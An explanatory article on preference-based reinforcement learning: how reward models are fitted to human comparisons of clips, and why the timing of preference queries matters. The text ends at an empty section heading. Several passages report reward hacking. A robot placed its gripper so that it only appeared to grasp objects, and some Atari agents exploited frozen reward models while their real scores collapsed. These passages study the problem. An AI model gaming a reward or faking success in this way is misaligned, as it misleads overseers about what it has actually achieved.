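# Preference-based reinforcement learning and the timing of preference queries

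## What preference-based reinforcement learning is and where timing enters

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act when nobody can write its goal as a formula. A person watches pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour and says which clip is better. A second program turns these answers into a numerical score, and the first program trains to raise that score. Researchers have used the method on simulated robots, video games and, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), large language models. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. They find that authors often use the two names interchangeably, though RLHF is becoming the wider term because it also covers other feedback, such as corrections and written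 comments.

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent. At each step it receives an observation of its environment, such as the joint angles of a robot or the picture on a game screen, and takes an action, such as a push at a joint or a move of the joystick. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy, and is now usually a neural network. After each action the environment normally returns a number called the reward, which is the agent's only information about what the task is. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

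A game score makes a convenient reward, but a backflip has no score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) uses the backflip as its example of a task that is easy to judge but hard to specify. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a simulated hopping robot. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a term that gave extra credit for height (weight 0.3), effort at the joints (0.1) and sliding backwards (0.05). Knowing what a backflip looks like doesn't determine those weights. The robot did flip, but the researchers judged it much less elegant than one that learned from comparisons a person made in under an hour.

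A badly written reward can also produce the wrong behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards, and others that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal. Demonstrations can replace a written reward when a person can perform the task, but few people can show a many-jointed robot with a non-human body how to move. A person also cannot score every action, since the agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The preference-based approach asks for a small number of judgements and fits a function to them, which supplies the reward everywhere else.

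### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the form of the method that most later work follows. The method divides the agent's behaviour into segments, which are short runs of consecutive observations and actions that a person sees as video clips of one to two seconds. A query is one request to compare two segments. The person's answer, called the label, can be the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell". A tie is recorded as an even split between the two clips, and "can't tell" answers are left out of the data.

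Clip length was a compromise. The system learned more from each longer clip but less from each frame, and people needed some time to understand the situation in even very short clips. The team therefore aimed for the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

The system uses the labels to fit a reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward for an observation and an action. The fit assumes that people are more likely to choose the segment with the higher total reward.

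Three processes then run at the same time. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the current reward model predicts. The system picks pairs of segments from this behaviour and sends them to a person to label. As the labels come back, the system refits the reward model, and the policy keeps training with the new version. The agent does not stop to wait for labels, and Kaufmann and colleagues regard this as key to making the method practical, since the person need not be present all the time.

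As a side effect, the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues chose training algorithms that tolerate such changes but learn only from fresh experience, which is wasteful. *PEBBLE* (2021), a later version of the loop, stores and reuses old experience. It recomputes all stored rewards each time the reward model changes, which made training more stable and greatly improved performance. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) still builds its experiments on that set-up. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) also recomputes stored rewards, but a language model answers the queries instead of a person.

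Researchers were already using comparisons to learn policies before 2017. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had an automated expert compare pairs of short runs that began in the same state. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, also used a program to provide the preferences. It ranked each new behaviour against the best so far, and the method learned competent policies on two small problems from a couple of dozen such rankings.

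### The scale of the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues applied this approach at a larger scale. They put 700 queries to a person for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. The backflip took 900 queries. A two-legged running robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800. In the driving game Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 queries to keep level with other cars, although the game's own score rewards overtaking them.

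People took three to five seconds to answer an average query, so the experiments with human labels needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. For Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million in a full run. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) put the share a person must review at around 0.1% in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the same work.

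On the robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 labels nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results on Atari were more mixed. The agent learned substantially in most games, but with human labels it never got past the first level of Qbert.

These results warrant caution because every curve with human labels comes from a single training run, whereas the comparison curves average three or five, and because the authors supplied some of the labels. Contractors labelled most of the standard tasks, but the authors labelled the backflip and the other new behaviours, and one author labelled two of the robot tasks. Many of the other results, including the tests of which parts of the method matter, used a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries using a known reward function. A simulated teacher that makes no errors is called an oracle.

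The experiments also show that labelling is expensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a day of computing for an Atari agent cost about $25, and that five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. Labels are still scarce enough that researchers commonly fix a label budget, the total number of queries allowed in a training run, and compare methods by how much the agent learns within it.

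### Why a label's timing matters

Timing matters much less in ordinary supervised learning. Suppose someone collects photographs of animals, labels them and fits a classifier. A photograph labeled "cat" is as useful on Friday as it was on Monday, and fitting the classifier does not change the photographs. In active learning, a branch of supervised learning, the program selects the examples for a person to label, so the question of which labels are worth paying for already arises. But the pool of examples usually stays the same while the program chooses.

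In preference-based reinforcement learning, the pool of behaviour available for labelling changes during training. Labels change the reward model, the reward model changes the policy, and the policy determines which behaviour exists to be labelled. Kaufmann and colleagues draw the contrast by noting that the agent both influences the distribution of the data and decides which data to have labelled. Wilson and colleagues had already observed that there is no natural distribution of queries to draw from, so someone has to decide where the clips come from.

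In the backflip example, the robot only twitches and falls over when training begins, so people can only label which falls are better than others. Training on the reward learned from those labels might produce a robot that leaves the ground and tips backwards, so that the clips now show half-turns in the air. No label covers a half-turn, so the reward model's predictions there are extrapolations. If they are too high, training will push the policy towards those situations.

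The state distribution is how often the current policy visits each situation, and it shifts for as long as the policy keeps learning. Leike and colleagues saw the effect of this shift in Pong, where an agent whose human feedback had stopped early ended up hitting the ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point.

New behaviour can also be harder to judge than old behaviour. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The team added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. Clips from an untrained policy would probably not have revealed the problem, because the pose became common only after training reinforced it.

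Labelling at the wrong moments may have hurt the 2017 results. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. Christiano and colleagues list several possible reasons, including human error, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven rate of labelling, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow range of situations. They also attribute irregular progress on one robot task to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule. They did not test these explanations separately, so the size of the timing effect is unknown.

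### Four questions about timing

Anyone who runs this loop must decide when in training to collect labels, how recent the behaviour in the clips should be, whether a particular query is worth asking now, and how long the answer may take. A system can get one of these right and another wrong, but they are easy to confuse because they all concern timing.

A query schedule determines how the label budget is divided over the course of training. Early labels matter because a policy that trains on an unfitted reward model can pick up habits that later labels fail to undo. For that reason, Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model to 500 comparisons before an Atari agent began to learn. But a random policy produces little behaviour worth comparing. *RIME* (2024) therefore argues for training the agent before the first query, since otherwise even elementary progress may take many queries.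 Later queries compare more competent behaviour, but by then the policy has spent much of its training on a poorer reward model. Christiano and colleagues queried most often at the start and reduced the rate as training went on.

When to query and how recent the queried behaviour should be are separate decisions, because a query late in training can concern a clip from early in training. The resulting label may be stale, meaning that it describes behaviour the current policy no longer produces. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that improving the reward model in situations the policy may never visit wastes queries. Labels also become stale after collection as the policy changes. In the Atari experiments, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight. *SENIOR* (2025) handles the two decisions separately. The user sets how often labelling sessions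 occur and how many queries each contains, and a sampling procedure then picks the segments.

Whether a query is worth asking now depends on what the answer could still change. The label adds little if the reward model already predicts the answer confidently, and it may add little if the answer would change the model but not the policy. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a simpler setting, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions. The agent can request a comparison for a fixed penalty, and does so only when the two actions that look best have similar expected rewards. The results so far are preliminary. The calculation is harder in the full problem, because a query that looks unhelpful now may become useful once the policy reaches new states, and each query made now leaves less of the query budget for later.

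The time an answer takes can mean either response time or answer delay. Response time is how long a person spends deciding once the clips are on the screen, which was three to five seconds in the 2017 experiments. Answer delay is the time from when the agent produces the behaviour to when the label reaches the reward model, including any wait for a contractor to start a shift. The policy keeps changing during this delay, so a clip that was current when the system chose it may be out of date when the label arrives.

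*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proposes sending out queries in batches, which shortens the wait because several people can answer at once. However, the system must choose every query in a batch before it sees the answer to any of them. Experiments with simulated teachers don't reveal this problem, because the answers arrive immediately unless the experimenter adds a delay. The oracle of Christiano and colleagues, for example, replied immediately.

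## Fitting a reward function to pairwise comparisons

A label records only which of two clips a person preferred, but the training algorithm needs a number for every step the agent takes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward, and expressed this as a formula for the probability of each choice. Fitting the reward model then means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

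### From totals to probabilities

Let R(A) be the sum of the reward model's predictions over all the steps of clip A. Each clip gets a weight, exp R, which grows exponentially with its total. The predicted chance that the person picks A is A's share of the combined weight:

P = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp R(A) gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = R(A) − R(B)

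The probability therefore depends only on the gap d. The formula is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. This is called the Bradley-Terry model, after Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

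The sum counts every step of the clip equally, which assumes that people don't care when in the clip a good moment comes. Christiano and colleagues thought it would also have been reasonable to give later steps less weight. Recent work still starts from the undiscounted sum. For example, *PrefO2O* (2026), which transfers preferences from offline to online training, fits its reward model with the same formula.

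### What one label does to the model

Let y be 1 if the person preferred A and 0 if the person preferred B. The loss on that label is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer:

L = −y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

The total loss adds this up over all the labels. To see what a single label does, differentiate the loss with respect to the gap. The slope of the logistic function is P(1 − P), and most of the terms cancel to leave P − y. The gradient with respect to the reward network's parameters is therefore

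∇L = (P − y) × (∇R(A) − ∇R(B))

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. If the person preferred A, the update raises A's predicted total reward and lowers B's. The update is scaled by 1 − P, the probability the model had given to the person preferring B.

Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 1.2 for clip A and 0.5 for clip B. The gap is 0.7, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is P = 0.67. If the person does pick A, the loss is 0.40, and training on that label widens the gap, with a gradient of size 0.33. The table also shows the other possible answers, and its last column assumes that some answers are random, as explained below.

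| Answer | Loss | Push on the gap | Push if 10% of answers are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 0.40 | up, 0.33 | up, 0.31 |
| B preferred | 1.10 | down, 0.67 | down, 0.57 |
| Tie | 0.75 | down, 0.17 | down, 0.13 |

In this example, an answer that contradicts the model pushes twice as hard as one that agrees with it. If the gap were already 4, an answer of A would push with a strength of only 0.02. The same label can therefore change the reward model a lot early in training and very little once the model strongly predicts that answer.

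Each label also affects the predicted reward equally at every step in the clip. If a two-second clip shows a robot standing still and then jumping, a label in its favour raises the predicted reward for standing still as much as for jumping. Only labels on other clips, where the robot stands still without jumping, can separate the two rewards. This is one reason the range of behaviour in the clips matters as well as the number of labels.

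### Random answers, ties and discarded queries

People misread a clip or press the wrong key at some constant rate, however obvious the right answer is, but the plain formula makes an error almost impossible when the gap is large enough. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers favour A, so the predicted probability becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05. In the example, it falls from 0.67 to 0.65.

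This correction has a large effect when the model predicts a big difference in reward. Suppose the model scores B 10 higher than A and the person presses the key for A by accident. Without the correction, the loss is about 10 and its gradient with respect to the reward difference is nearly at its maximum size of 1.0. With the correction, the loss cannot exceed 3.0 and the gradient shrinks to less than 0.001, so one mistake hardly changes a model that many other labels support. The drawback is that a correct label also has little effect when the model is confidently wrong.

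A tie sets y to one half. The push is then P − 0.5, which moves the two totals closer together, whichever is higher. Ties are common in games where points are rare, because often neither clip contains any. Christiano and colleagues report that ties still gave the reward model significant information as long as they were not too frequent. Contractors on the pendulum task were told to expect many ties, when the pendulum had fallen over, and many "can't tell" answers, when it had swung off the screen. "Can't tell" answers are not used in the fit.

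### Several reward models, one scale

With only a few hundred labels, a neural network can memorise the answers without learning a reward that generalises to new clips. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, usually of three networks, each on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement. They also held back about 37% of the data from each network for validation, and adjusted the penalty on large weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

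The policy trained on the average of the networks' outputs, which the team first normalised separately because each network could settle on its own scale. The team also used disagreement between the networks to help choose queries. It's hard to say how much the averaging contributed, because the comparison run with a single network also had to use random queries.

The team normalized the reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari before passing it to the policy. They could choose these values freely because the labels don't determine them.

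### What comparisons cannot determine

Preference labels on clips of equal length cannot determine the reward function's additive constant, however many there are. Adding a constant c to the predicted reward at every step raises the total for every 25-step clip by 25c, so the difference between any two totals stays the same, and so does every predicted probability.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best policy if all episodes are equally long, but it can if episodes can end early. For example, if an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step until it reaches the exit, the best policy is to leave quickly. If 2 points are added to every step, the agent gains 1 point for each step it stays inside, so the best policy is to avoid the exit forever. Comparisons between equally long clips come out the same in both cases. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) demonstrate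 this problem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their maze-like tasks, reward models fitted in the usual way performed extremely badly until the team added a workaround.

Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from all their tasks. Their stated reason was that the end of an episode gives away information about the goal, for instance when an episode stops because the robot has fallen. Knox and colleagues suspect that the hidden constant is also partly why fixed-length episodes are so common in this research.

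Comparisons alone can't separate the scale of the reward from the person's reliability. The rationality coefficient, beta, multiplies the reward gap before it enters the logistic function, so a gap of 0.7 with beta at 1 gives the same probability as a gap of 1.4 with beta at 0.5. A careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones can therefore produce the same pattern of answers. Most researchers fix beta at 1, so the scale of the fitted reward reflects both the strength of the person's preferences and their reliability. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes the reward's weight relative to other terms in training, such as a bonus for trying varied actions. Normalising the reward keeps that relative weight steady.

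Comparisons made without error can reveal less about a reward function than comparisons with some errors. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss is worth −10. The gamble is worth taking if a win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. Someone who compares the outcomes without error will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the labels aren't enough to decide whether to gamble. A person who sometimes errs picks the worse outcome more often when the two are close in value, so the error rate gives information about the size of the gap.

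### Clips against frames, comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues compared clips with single frames on the robot tasks, using an oracle to supply the preferences. Clips gave much better performance, and the team estimated that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to match it. People took only slightly longer to judge a short clip than a single frame. The team didn't run this test on Atari, where the reward model takes four consecutive frames, but they found that the extra context in longer clips often made Atari comparisons easier. However, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that comparing two actions in a single situation can be easy for a person and gives a richer training signal, because the label applies to one decision rather than a whole clip.

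Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them, especially on the robot tasks. Their experiment used scores from an oracle, so it did not test human consistency. The oracle supplied the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number directly. Comparisons worked much better than these scores on the robot tasks. The team thought this was because the size of the reward varies so much there that exact totals are hard to predict.

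In the Atari games, comparisons and scores led to clearly different performance from game to game, but neither was consistently better. The researchers had clipped the rewards in those games, so the model in effect only had to predict whether a reward was positive or negative, and variation in reward size was no longer a problem. A program generated the scores consistently, so neither result shows how inconsistent human scores would affect learning.

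### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Summed reward can be a poor description of what people notice. Two clips from the maze might each last two steps and start five steps from the exit, with the agent walking towards the exit in one and away from it in the other. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. Most people would surely pick the one where the agent walks towards the exit.

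Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. Let V be the most reward the agent could expect from a given situation, and Q the most it could expect after first taking a particular action there. A step's regret is V − Q, and a clip's regret is the sum over its steps. The preference formula stays the same except that the gap is now B's regret minus A's.

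When actions have predictable results, a clip's regret equals V at the start, minus the reward collected, minus V at the end. In the maze, V is −5 at the start. The agent that walks towards the exit collects −2 and ends where V is −3, so its regret is −5 + 2 + 3 = 0. The other agent also collects −2 but ends where V is −7, so its regret is −5 + 2 + 7 = 4. The predicted chance of preferring the first agent's clip rises from 0.50 to 0.98.

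The team tested both models on people. They taught paid volunteers the rules of a delivery game, in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and then asked them to compare short clips. After removing participants who seemed not to understand the game, they had 1,812 labels from 50 people. The regret model predicted these labels modestly better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. These losses mean that the two models gave the actual answers a typical probability of about 57% and 54%.

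With roughly 20 to 90 training labels, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of clips only to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than a random policy without it. These results come from one small grid, where the effects of every action were certain, and from people who had just learned the reward rules.

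Knox and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited labels, the regret model recovers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, including in tasks where the hidden constant causes problems. But the model requires people to recognise good decisions, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task. It also takes a lot of computation, because V and Q change every time the reward model changes, and the team had to approximate them.

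*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret but the system fits a reward in the usual way. The fitted function is then an estimate of the optimal advantage, which is regret with the sign reversed. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) prove in *Contrastive Preference Learning* that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so treating the estimate as a reward may do less harm than one would expect.

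People's answers also depend on their instructions. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent got there, which is close to telling them to add up rewards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied ways to influence people's answers. Showing people each clip's reward total or regret brought their answers close to whichever model the researchers chose, as did training people to follow that model. Rewording the question helped only in some cases. When people had to apply their training to a new task, they stopped following one of the two models, perhaps because the work was too tiring.

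### Fitting the policy without a reward model

If the reward model exists only to train the policy, it may be possible to skip it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 for language models, does this by turning the problem around. Suppose a policy earns reward but pays a penalty for straying from a fixed reference policy. The best policy then has a known form, and solving that form for the reward of a response y to a prompt gives

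reward(y) = τ × ln(policy(y) / reference(y)) + τ × ln Z

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt and is impractical to compute. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so Z cancels out of the difference between their rewards, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out. The remaining difference goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training adjusts the policy itself to fit the labels.

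Hejna and colleagues extended the idea to clips with many steps by basing the preference model on regret. They used a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, in which an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. The gap in the preference formula then becomes the difference between two sums of log-probabilities, one for each clip. The probabilities of all actions in a situation must add up to one, so the fit no longer leaves a constant undetermined. DPO is the special case in which each clip has one step and both start in the same situation.

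On six simulated robot-arm tasks, with many comparisons per clip, this method beat the reinforcement learning baselines on five. Learning from images, it ran 1.6 times as fast as a method with a reward model and used less than a quarter of the parameters. However, the labels came from a program that compared clips by regret, exactly as the method assumes. With 100 or 500 labels from people, the results were mixed. The method scored 109 on one hopping-robot dataset, against 89 and 87 for two reward-model methods, but 48 against their 72 and 77 on a walking-robot dataset. The team suspects that the person who labelled the walking data followed fixed rules that don't match regret.

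That test also shows an advantage of reward models, which can score any amount of unlabelled behaviour, whereas a direct method learns only from labelled pairs. Because they had so few labels, Hejna and colleagues first trained a network to predict the person's choices between whole clips, then used it to label the rest of the data.

Interest in direct methods has continued, especially in robotics. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) repeats the objection that summed reward fails to capture human preference. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) argues that reward models and reinforcement learning make the usual approach hard to scale for robots, but notes that direct methods still need paired feedback. *RoDiF* (2026) uses preferences to adjust diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually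 removing noise from random numbers.

Random outcomes are a harder problem for DPO. A prompt and response always combine into the same text, but a robot's action can have a different result each time. Khorasani and colleagues note that the theory behind DPO covers only single decisions or environments without randomness. Like DPO, their alternative fits the policy's log-probabilities to the labels, but it also keeps the agent exploring and can turn numerical rewards into extra comparisons. In a test with partly artificial labels, it beat reward-model methods in a grid world with random outcomes.

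In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue that Hejna and colleagues' formula treats every clip as if the best policy had produced it. If a clip turned out badly because an early, clumsy policy produced it, the result looks like bad luck, a problem that bears directly on stale labels. To fix this, they store each clip with the policy that produced it and include that policy in the regret calculation.

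In their tests, the older direct method did worse than a reward-model baseline in 23 of 24 task-dataset combinations, using labels from a simulated teacher that may have been noisier than the original labels. The new method beat the same baseline in 14 of the 24. It gained the most on a bin-picking task but consistently lost on door opening, so reward models are still clearly useful.

Online collection suits this method because the system can always identify which policy produced a clip. Starting from scratch on five tasks, the online version performed about as well as Cho and colleagues' version of PEBBLE and used 8.8% as many parameters. Its results depended heavily on which clips the system selected for its queries.

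## Spreading labels over the training run

A reward model has to extrapolate once the policy does things that nobody has labelled, like the half-turns in the backflip example. It can fit every label and still extrapolate badly. Suppose a walking robot has leaned forward by up to 20 degrees so far, and it made more progress in the clips where it leaned further. The fitted model predicts more reward for leaning further, so training pushes the robot past the angle at which it falls.

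Training also runs into such errors more often than chance would suggest. If 100 new manoeuvres are all equally good, and a reward model's errors on them average zero with a standard deviation of 1, the manoeuvre with the highest predicted reward will be overrated by about 2.5. With 1,000 manoeuvres, the figure is about 3.2. The policy moves towards the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so it ends up with behaviour that the model overrates. Labels collected during training can cover that behaviour and lower its predicted reward, but labels collected beforehand can do so only if they happened to include it.

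### Labelling only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested a "no online queries" condition, in which the system collected labels only at the beginning of training. An oracle gave the usual 700 labels for each robot task and 5,000 for each Atari game, 500 fewer than usual. The team averaged results over five runs for each robot task and three for each game.

The offline reward models did poorly, and the team blamed the shifting state distribution. Each model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to the endless rallies mentioned earlier.

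The likely reason is that an untrained Pong player misses most balls, so its clips show it losing many points and winning very few. A reward model fitted to those clips can learn to penalise misses without learning to reward winning shots. If the model predicts −1 for a miss and 0 for everything else, an endless rally and a game in which the agent wins every point both total 0, so the reward doesn't favour winning.

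Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback in general has to be interwoven with training. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it changed two things at once. The offline agents had no late labels, and all their labels came from the behaviour of an untrained policy. A fixed set of clips that showed more of the game might have done better. The missing 500 Atari labels probably mattered little, since agents with only 3,300 oracle labels spread over training came close to the true-reward agent in Pong.

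### Finished reward models and new agents

If late labels help only by covering skilled behaviour, a reward model from a completed run should be good enough to train a second agent. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated recordings of a human expert and then learned from preferences. In the full version, an oracle gave 500 labels before the main training and 6,300 more over 50 million steps. For each game, they froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

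The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model, though its task seemed easier. Its reward stayed fixed during training, and the labels behind that reward covered everything from early play to skilled play. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the actual score collapsed. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent collects reward in a way the designer didn't intend.

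The reward models' imprecision was part of the problem. Their predicted reward generally matched the true reward well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. Ibarz and colleagues think this made the models exploitable in games where an agent can benefit from badly timed reward. For example, an agent could keep returning to the moment just before scoring a point if the model already gives reward there.

 

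Online labelling can repair such a loophole because the exploit appears in the clips once the policy uses it often enough. Near the end of training, the published schedule collects about five labels per 100,000 steps. If an exploit takes up a tenth of the agent's play and the system draws clips at random, 19% of pairs will contain at least one clip of it, which gives roughly one useful label every 100,000 steps. Performance still dropped temporarily in some online runs, especially when labels were noisy, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

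In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for the conditions that make a finished reward model fail. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and 2,000 synthetic comparisons collected in 50 equal batches. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied how long the agent trained between batches. Total training ranged from 1 million steps (20,000 per batch) to 8 million (160,000 per batch). They ran each setting ten times and trained five new agents on each finished reward model.

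More practice between batches improved the first agent but made the new ones worse. With 8 million steps, the first agent became skilled early, so most of the labelled clips showed fast running. With 1 million, the clips covered slow, moderate and fast running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model in the long runs overfitted to good behaviour and gave poor guidance to beginners. New agents need that guidance because they start as beginners, while the first agent no longer needed it.

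The effect did not appear in a small grid world, where longer training left the new agents' performance largely unchanged. In another grid world, with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, the first agent mostly stayed in the rewarding room, so few labels covered the other one. When the reward model was a single network, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, some earning close to nothing. When it averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first.

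Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes where they have no labels. If five networks had independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of 0.45, and the overrating of 2.5 in the earlier example would shrink to about 1.1. Real networks share some of their errors, so the gain is usually smaller. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward network, which may have made their frozen models easier to exploit, though neither team tested this on Atari. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and that the Atari failures may have a different cause.

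These failures may not matter to someone who wants only a trained policy and can discard the reward model afterwards, but they matter to anyone who hopes to reuse it with a better algorithm or a larger network. Labels that closely follow one agent's behavior suit that agent, but a reusable reward model also needs labels on the mistakes agents make early in training.

### Covering the space before asking

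If reward models fail where they have no labels, one could also argue for collecting all the labels at once, by having the system explore widely first and then asking people about the results. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) worked out when this is enough in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues object to continuous labelling for practical reasons. If every round of labels depends on new behaviour, people have to wait while the agent produces it. An earlier workshop version of their paper, *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*, adds that people may also have to stay involved while engineers tune the settings and choose between models. If all the clips are ready in advance, many people can label them in parallel and then leave.

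In this method, the agent first explores without any reward and collects pairs of complete runs. People then label the pairs, the system fits a reward function to the labels, and a policy trains on that reward. The difficult part is choosing informative pairs before anyone has answered a query.

Zhan and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and height, with unknown weights. Let Δ be the difference between the average features of two policies. A matrix Σ keeps a running record of the differences chosen so far, and the system picks the pair of policies with the largest value of

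score = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

The system then adds ΔΔᵀ to Σ. Suppose Σ starts as the identity matrix, one available pair differs by 3 in speed, and another differs by 2 in height. Their scores are 9 and 4, so the system picks the speed pair. That choice raises the speed entry of Σ from 1 to 10, which lowers the speed pair's score to 0.9. The height pair still scores 4, so the system picks it next. The scores don't depend on people's answers, so the system can plan every query before asking the first one.

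The team proves that enough labels collected this way produce a policy close to the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the sufficient number grows in proportion to

κ² H⁵ d² / ε²

where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in a run. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels, and doubling the length of the runs takes 32 times as many. These numbers describe a guarantee, so a real task may need far fewer.

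The factor κ grows exponentially with the largest total reward a run can earn because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. At a reward gap of 5, the curve is about 38 times less steep than at a gap of 0, so labels provide little information about the exact size of a large gap. Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem in a second method that compares single actions. The number of labels it needs depends on how much one action can affect the total reward of a run, which may be much less than the total itself.

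The guarantee does not depend on how complicated the environment's dynamics are, but exploration has to produce a model of those dynamics that is accurate on average for every policy under consideration. The features must also be known. Both conditions are hard to meet in an Atari game played from raw pixels. In Pong, exploration would have to include winning shots, which an untrained player almost never makes.

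The theorem and the Pong failure are compatible because Christiano and colleagues collected early labels on narrow behaviour, while Zhan and colleagues assume exploration that leaves no important gap. Zhan and colleagues cite *PEBBLE* as a practical example of their four steps, but it matches them only loosely. PEBBLE first explores without a reward, then queries the teacher in repeated sessions, and the later sessions can include behaviour shaped by earlier labels.

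### Adding new labels to an old set

Many projects already have some labels, and recent work builds on them. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) begin with an offline dataset that may be biased, show the wrong kind of behaviour, or come from a rater of limited competence. They argue that these defects make systematic online learning essential.

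Their method, posterior sampling for preference learning (PSPL), keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and possible dynamics of the environment. The offline labels narrow this distribution before the agent acts. The online stage is based on top-two Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible candidates from the distribution and tests them against each other. As evidence accumulates, the method draws implausible candidates less often.

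PSPL weights the old labels by the rater's estimated competence. Without this weighting, a large set of poor labels could make the system confident in the wrong reward. Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on the expected shortfall of the final policy and report better results than existing methods on simulated tasks and image generation. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* covers the same method and includes tests with wrong estimates of competence. The image experiments used more than 500,000 existing comparisons, far more than most control projects have.

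Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also compromise, by making their queries in batches. They choose each batch by experimental design, much as Zhan and colleagues choose their whole set, but they can use new behaviour and new answers to choose the next batch. With fewer batches, the method is closer to labelling everything at once. They report that a small number of queries gives results competitive with training on the true reward.

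### A decaying schedule in numbers

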